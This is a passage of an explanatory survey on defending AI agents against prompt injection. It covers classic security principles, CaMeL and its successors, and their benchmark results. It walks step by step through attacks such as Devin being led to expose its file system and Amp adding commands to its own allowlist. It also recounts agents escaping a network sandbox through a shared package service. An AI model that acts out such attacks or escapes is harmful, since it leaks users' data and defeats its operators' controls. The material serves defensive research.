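- Secure information flow: sensitive data never reaches a place where it doesn't belong, even through a series of permitted steps.
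- Human weak link: designers allow for people who approve the wrong request, set a rule too loosely or write a bug.

The researchers then sorted eleven real attacks by the principles each one violated.

| Attack | Least privilege | Tamper resistance | Complete mediation | Information flow | Human weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot data theft | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Devin exposed ports | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
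| ChatGPT SpAIware | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Amp command execution | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| DeepSeek account takeover | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Terminal DiLLMa | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| ChatGPT Operator injection | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Devin secret leaks | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Cursor AgentFlayer | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Claude Code data theft | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| AI ClickFix | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |

The table marks all eleven attacks as violating the information flow principle, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any data theft violates that principle by definition. Ten of the eleven attacks also come from one source, Embrace The Red, which is one of the paper's affiliations. The table shows that old principles can describe attacks on agents, but whether they could have prevented those attacks depends on the fix in each case.

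The attack on Devin, a coding agent, went as follows:

1. The attacker put instructions on a website, and Devin visited the site during its work.
2. The instructions made Devin start a web server that offered its entire file system.
3. Devin had a tool for opening a port, a numbered connection point, so that developers could test their work. It used the tool to make the server reachable from the internet.
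4. Devin sent the server's address to the attacker, who could then read all the files.

The proposed fix is to limit the tool to a short list of safe ports and to let people change the list only from outside the sandbox. This is an ordinary firewall rule, and it applies no matter what the model does. But the right list may vary by task, and a hijacked agent could still serve the files through a port that the developer needs for testing. The company would also have to restrict which files the server can read.

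The coding agent Amp has a settings file that lists the commands it can run without approval. A prompt injection made Amp add commands to that list. If Amp can't write to the file, the attack fails, just as it would against a conventional program.

### Three obstacles and a broken sandbox

The same researchers describe three problems that they can't yet solve.

An agent's permissions have to change with each task, and the reference monitor needs exact rules to enforce them. But users write requests such as "don't share anything sensitive", and no formal language defines "sensitive". A second model could translate the request into rules or judge each action, but the trusted computing base would then include a component that attackers can mislead.

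It is also hard to establish where an instruction came from. A digital signature can help by proving who wrote a document, but a known author can still write something harmful.

The third problem is that models blend their inputs. Information-flow control attaches labels such as "confidential" or "untrusted" to data, and passes them on to whatever a program computes from that data. If an ordinary program adds two numbers, the sum gets only their labels. A model can draw on its whole context for every word, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries every label in the context. Once the mail assistant has read one outsider's email and one customer record, everything it writes counts as both untrusted and confidential. After a few more steps, every output carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one output from another.

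Critics of the continuity view also doubt that a sandbox can hold a very capable model. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had blocked its agents from connecting directly to the internet. The agents could still reach a shared service for downloading software packages, and they got it to send requests to other sites for them. They also used it to pass messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The researchers reply that this was a failure of complete mediation, not of the principle. That is true, but defenders of the principle could say the same about any escape, so the argument is weak on its own.

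One advantage of permission rules over training is that a company can tighten them without losing earlier protection. If it removes a permission and changes nothing else, every action that was impossible before remains impossible. Training does not guarantee this, and GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on one of OpenAI's own injection tests.

### The argument that agents change security in kind

Dykstra starts from what people understand about their systems. No organisation has ever fully understood its software, but reviewers and investigators could at least assume that the software took no part in their analysis. A coding agent may find a flaw, write the patch, write the tests for it and summarise the work for the person who has to approve it. Someone who hijacks the agent can influence both the patch and the evidence that would reveal its flaws.

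Dykstra describes four changes. Agents produce work faster than people can review it (pace). Several people, models and automated systems contribute to one change, so it's hard to say who made it (authorship). A system's fluent explanation may not match how it reached its decision (opacity). Agents also have power over code and security settings (delegation), so gaps in people's understanding raise the question of who may act.

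Companies have always delegated work to employees whose minds they can't inspect, but Dykstra argues that institutions have grown up around human delegates. Companies can question or discipline an employee, who works slowly enough to be supervised through meetings and audits and often admits to being unsure. An outsider has to deceive an employee in person, but can influence an agent through any text it reads.

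Some of these differences, such as pace, are of degree, and a company can assign a responsible person to each agent. The claim about evidence concerns a more fundamental difference, although it has a precedent that Dykstra mentions for another purpose. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserted a back door into programs and into new copies of itself, so people who read the source code would find nothing. Engineers can check such a compiler against an independent one. Dykstra likewise recommends "decoupled evidence", which for a coding agent could mean tests that the agent didn't write.

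The two views partly concern different failures. Old defences work best against forbidden actions. A reference monitor, for example, can stop the mail assistant from sending out the customer table, however convincing the model's reasons are. Dykstra's argument is strongest for permitted actions with harmful content, because the monitor can't detect a subtle flaw in a patch that the agent is allowed to submit.

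### Least agency

OWASP's risk list introduces a principle called least agency, which TechRepublic defines as granting only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, and least agency limits what it can decide. For the mail assistant, a company could apply it like this:

1. Write down the job, such as answering customers' questions about their own orders.
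2. Remove every tool that the job doesn't need, including calendar invitations and web requests.
3. Take away choices that the job doesn't require. The lookup tool returns only the record of the customer whose message the assistant is answering, and the mail tool replies only to the address in that record.
4. Leave the rest to the model, such as finding the right order and wording the answer.

An outsider's injection can now obtain at most the outsider's own record, instead of all 10,000. Forging another customer's address doesn't help, because the reply goes to the real customer. Ordinary code enforces both limits. However, the assistant can no longer tell an employee which customers are still waiting for a delivery. For such questions, the company could use a second agent that never reads outside text.

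*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a very restrictive agent design called the action selector. The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results, so injected text in the results can't reach it. This is very safe, but the agent can't answer a customer's email because the model never sees what the email says.

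### Lowering privileges to those of the writer

The rule that David C repeats, which gives a model only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing, also works without trusting the model. If the context contains text from several people, the natural extension is

agent's privileges = what every one of those people may do

On the mail assistant, the rule works in four steps:

1. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. The assistant starts with the employee's privileges.
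2. The mail tool returns an outsider's message. Outsiders can't look up customers or send mail from the company's account, so the scaffolding switches off both tools.
3. The assistant summarises the message for the employee. An injection can distort the summary but can't fetch a single record.
4. If the employee wants to send an answer that needs customer data, the assistant starts again with an empty context and an instruction that the employee has written.

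Kenneth Biba described a similar rule for operating systems in the 1970s. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program that reads less trustworthy data becomes less trusted. Under both rules, privileges can only fall, so the mail assistant would lose its tools as soon as it did its main job. Even a customer record could trigger the rule if the customer had written the delivery notes in it.

The fourth step is also a weak point, because the employee may paste the assistant's summary into the new request, along with the outsider's text. Stored memories carry the same risk unless each has a permanent record of who influenced it.

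### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an agent use its tools in a task that involves hostile text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as Willison's dual-LLM design combined with tags, called capabilities, that control where data may go. In the dual-LLM design, a privileged model plans the work and a quarantined model reads untrusted data.

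Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to answer this morning's questions about delivery dates.

1. The privileged model sees the request and the tool descriptions but no mail. It writes a program:

```
for each message in this morning's mail:
    record = look up the customer who sent it
    answer = quarantined model drafts a reply from message and record
    send answer to that customer
```

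2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps each message and record in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and writes the draft. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The draft inherits the tags of both the message and the record.
5. Before sending, the interpreter compares the tags with the company's policy. A customer may receive an answer based on their own record, but the policy blocks one that contains somebody else's.

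An injected instruction to retrieve the whole customer table now fails because the program contains no step that reads the table and the outsider can't add one. CaMeL also reduces the blending problem because each call to the quarantined model involves only a few pieces of data, so its output carries only a few labels.

The outsider can still influence what the draft contains. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked definitions to show that an injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan, but can produce a wrong answer that the plan then uses. Without tags, it can also make the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply. Tags that track data but ignore the program's branches leave a smaller leak. If the plan chooses between two messages based on an answer that reflects a secret, the recipient learns something about the secret from which message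 arrives.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports further gaps in CaMeL's software. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make it count as trusted. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover, so an attacker could use the pattern of failures to extract a secret one bit at a time.

A fixed plan offers little protection if the plan is to follow whatever instructions the data contains. One test task required the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With policy checks off, the privileged model wrote a program that turned instructions in the file into tool calls, so the attacker's text determined what the agent did.

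### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel settings and 35 attacker goals. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with RANDORI, an agent of their own. The results with GPT-5.2 were:

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
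|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

Switching on the checks stopped every attack in the completed runs but also prevented CaMeL from completing nearly half its tasks. Some tasks require actions that a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill read from an untrusted file. The mail assistant would face the same conflict if a customer wrote from a new address and asked for an invoice to be sent there.

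*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL reduced task completion less for stronger models. They used a different benchmark, in which several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures exclude the losses that policy checks cause.

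CaMeL also ran significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences in tests for *ToolFence* (2026). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88× for a CaMeL-style design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attackers could still fool that design's added checks with fake cookie banners or altered pixels.

### Later systems that lose fewer tasks

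RANDORI improves on CaMeL in two ways. It first tests and corrects its program on a simulated bank, so that it never has to rewrite the program after seeing real outside data. The program can also endorse a particular untrusted value, which means accepting it for a use that would normally require trusted data. The model chooses what to endorse before it reads anything from outside. Garby and colleagues also give computer-checked proofs that their interpreter enforces its rules on data flow.

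Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task, paying whatever bill a file contained, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked this attack but completed only 30 of 48 tasks instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another. Rules about data flow cannot distinguish a real bill from a false one if the user has decided to trust the file.

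The size of RANDORI's advantage is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. The 95% range for the completion rate is 56% to 94% for RANDORI and 11% to 64% for CaMeL with policy checks.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the model write its program in a language with strict types. Before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it could break the policy. Unlike CaMeL's planner, this agent can look at results before writing its next program. Garby and colleagues report that it resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's chat tasks. But it too completed only 8 of 21 tasks with its policies on, compared with 15 without them. CaMeL completed 7. Better engineering didn't prevent this loss of completed tasks, because many of the tasks involve data flows that a secure policy has to refuse.

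Simpler designs may offer a better balance between security and task completion. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that rewrote its injections after seeing which ones worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Progent, which allows only the tool calls that the user's request requires, and ROPE, which accepts sensitive values only if they trace back to the user, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. On the small model GPT-4o-mini, 7.7% of the adaptive attacks got past Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence.

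Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and 43% to 64% of the time when the user named the action. Vague requests such as "Deal with the morning's mail" are also the hardest type for CaMeL, because no one can plan replies to unread messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because its actions should rarely depend on untrusted text, and that holds when an employee asks for something specific.

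### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill et al. showed that this protection can fail when several agents work together. They built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database.

The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole request, including the attacker's instruction, as coming from its user, and planned an extra step that emailed the data to an outsider.

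The repair, multi-CaMeL, closely resembles a prepared statement. One agent sends another a fixed instruction and, separately, a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the variables' contents. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed in advance, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so a tailored attack would be a harder test.

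Multi-CaMeL needs every agent in the group to follow the same protocol, and email between companies has no such protocol. A fixed plan wouldn't necessarily stop a self-replicating injection from spreading through that email, because the quarantined model could copy the attacker's text into its draft and the plan would send it. The assistant would then pass on the attack, even though the attack can't make it misuse its own tools.

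### How little anyone has tested

Truong-Le and colleagues also collected the 452 safeguards that their 98 sources propose. They found 660 cases in which a source links a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 of these pairs, or 42%.

| Result for the pair | Pairs | Share of all 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protection | 32 | 5% |
| Partial protection | 107 | 16% |
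| Limited protection | 139 | 21% |
| Not assessed | 382 | 58% |

An untested safeguard may still work. A sandbox that blocks all network access, for example, doesn't need to be tested against every wording of an attack. But calling a defence "strong" may also overstate its protection, because the word describes how it performed under the conditions of the original test. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% through once the attacker adapted. Results also depend on the task. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that defended agents completed far fewer tasks when the work was open-ended and changed along the way.

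Most of the safeguards also aim at prevention or detection. Of the 452, 247 try to prevent an attack, 141 try to detect one, and 48 limit the damage, but only 14 repair what an attack has changed and 2 support recovery afterwards. The exact counts are uncertain because one coder found 412 safeguards and the other 218, but this disagreement can't explain such a large shortage of repair and recovery measures.

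### Defences for each dimension

| Dimension | Carries over | Needs changing | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where an attacker gets in | Write protection for settings, memory and instruction files | Input checks, replaced where possible by a plan made before reading | A guaranteed separation of instructions and data inside the model |
| How much damage follows | Sandboxes and least privilege | Permissions that fit the task, plus limits on what the agent decides | A reliable way to turn a user's request into exact permissions |
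| How fast it happens | Rate limits and protected backups | Human approval, kept for rare and serious actions | A dependable check on permitted actions with harmful content |
| What record it leaves | Separate accounts and logs that the agent can't alter | Logging, extended to the full context and its sources | A way to prove from the model itself why it acted |
| How it spreads | Isolation and removal of shared malicious files | Messages between agents, with instructions and data kept apart | Trustworthy records of origin across companies, and tested cleanup |

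Rate limits can still reduce the harm a hijacked agent does. Suppose the company lets the mail assistant open at most 20 customer records an hour, which might be enough for normal work. A hijacked assistant would then need almost three weeks to copy all 10,000 records. The limit works even if nobody knows the assistant has been hijacked. It doesn't help if the attacker needs only one valuable record or one false payment.

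Human approval needs more change because people who are asked to approve many actions tend to stop checking them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. Least agency, which means giving an agent only the freedom to act that its task requires, helps by removing most of the actions that would need approval. For example, if an assistant can reply only to the customer it is dealing with and use only that customer's record, an employee doesn't need to check every recipient.

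Cleanup has the largest gap between what companies need and what researchers have tested. After an attack on the search form, the company can repair the code and restore the database from a backup. After an attack on the mail assistant, it also has to find every note, record and sent message that the attacker's text influenced. A backup may contain that text too, in which case restoring the assistant's memory from it would bring the injection back. The company can't tell which stored items came from the malicious email unless it recorded their sources before the attack.
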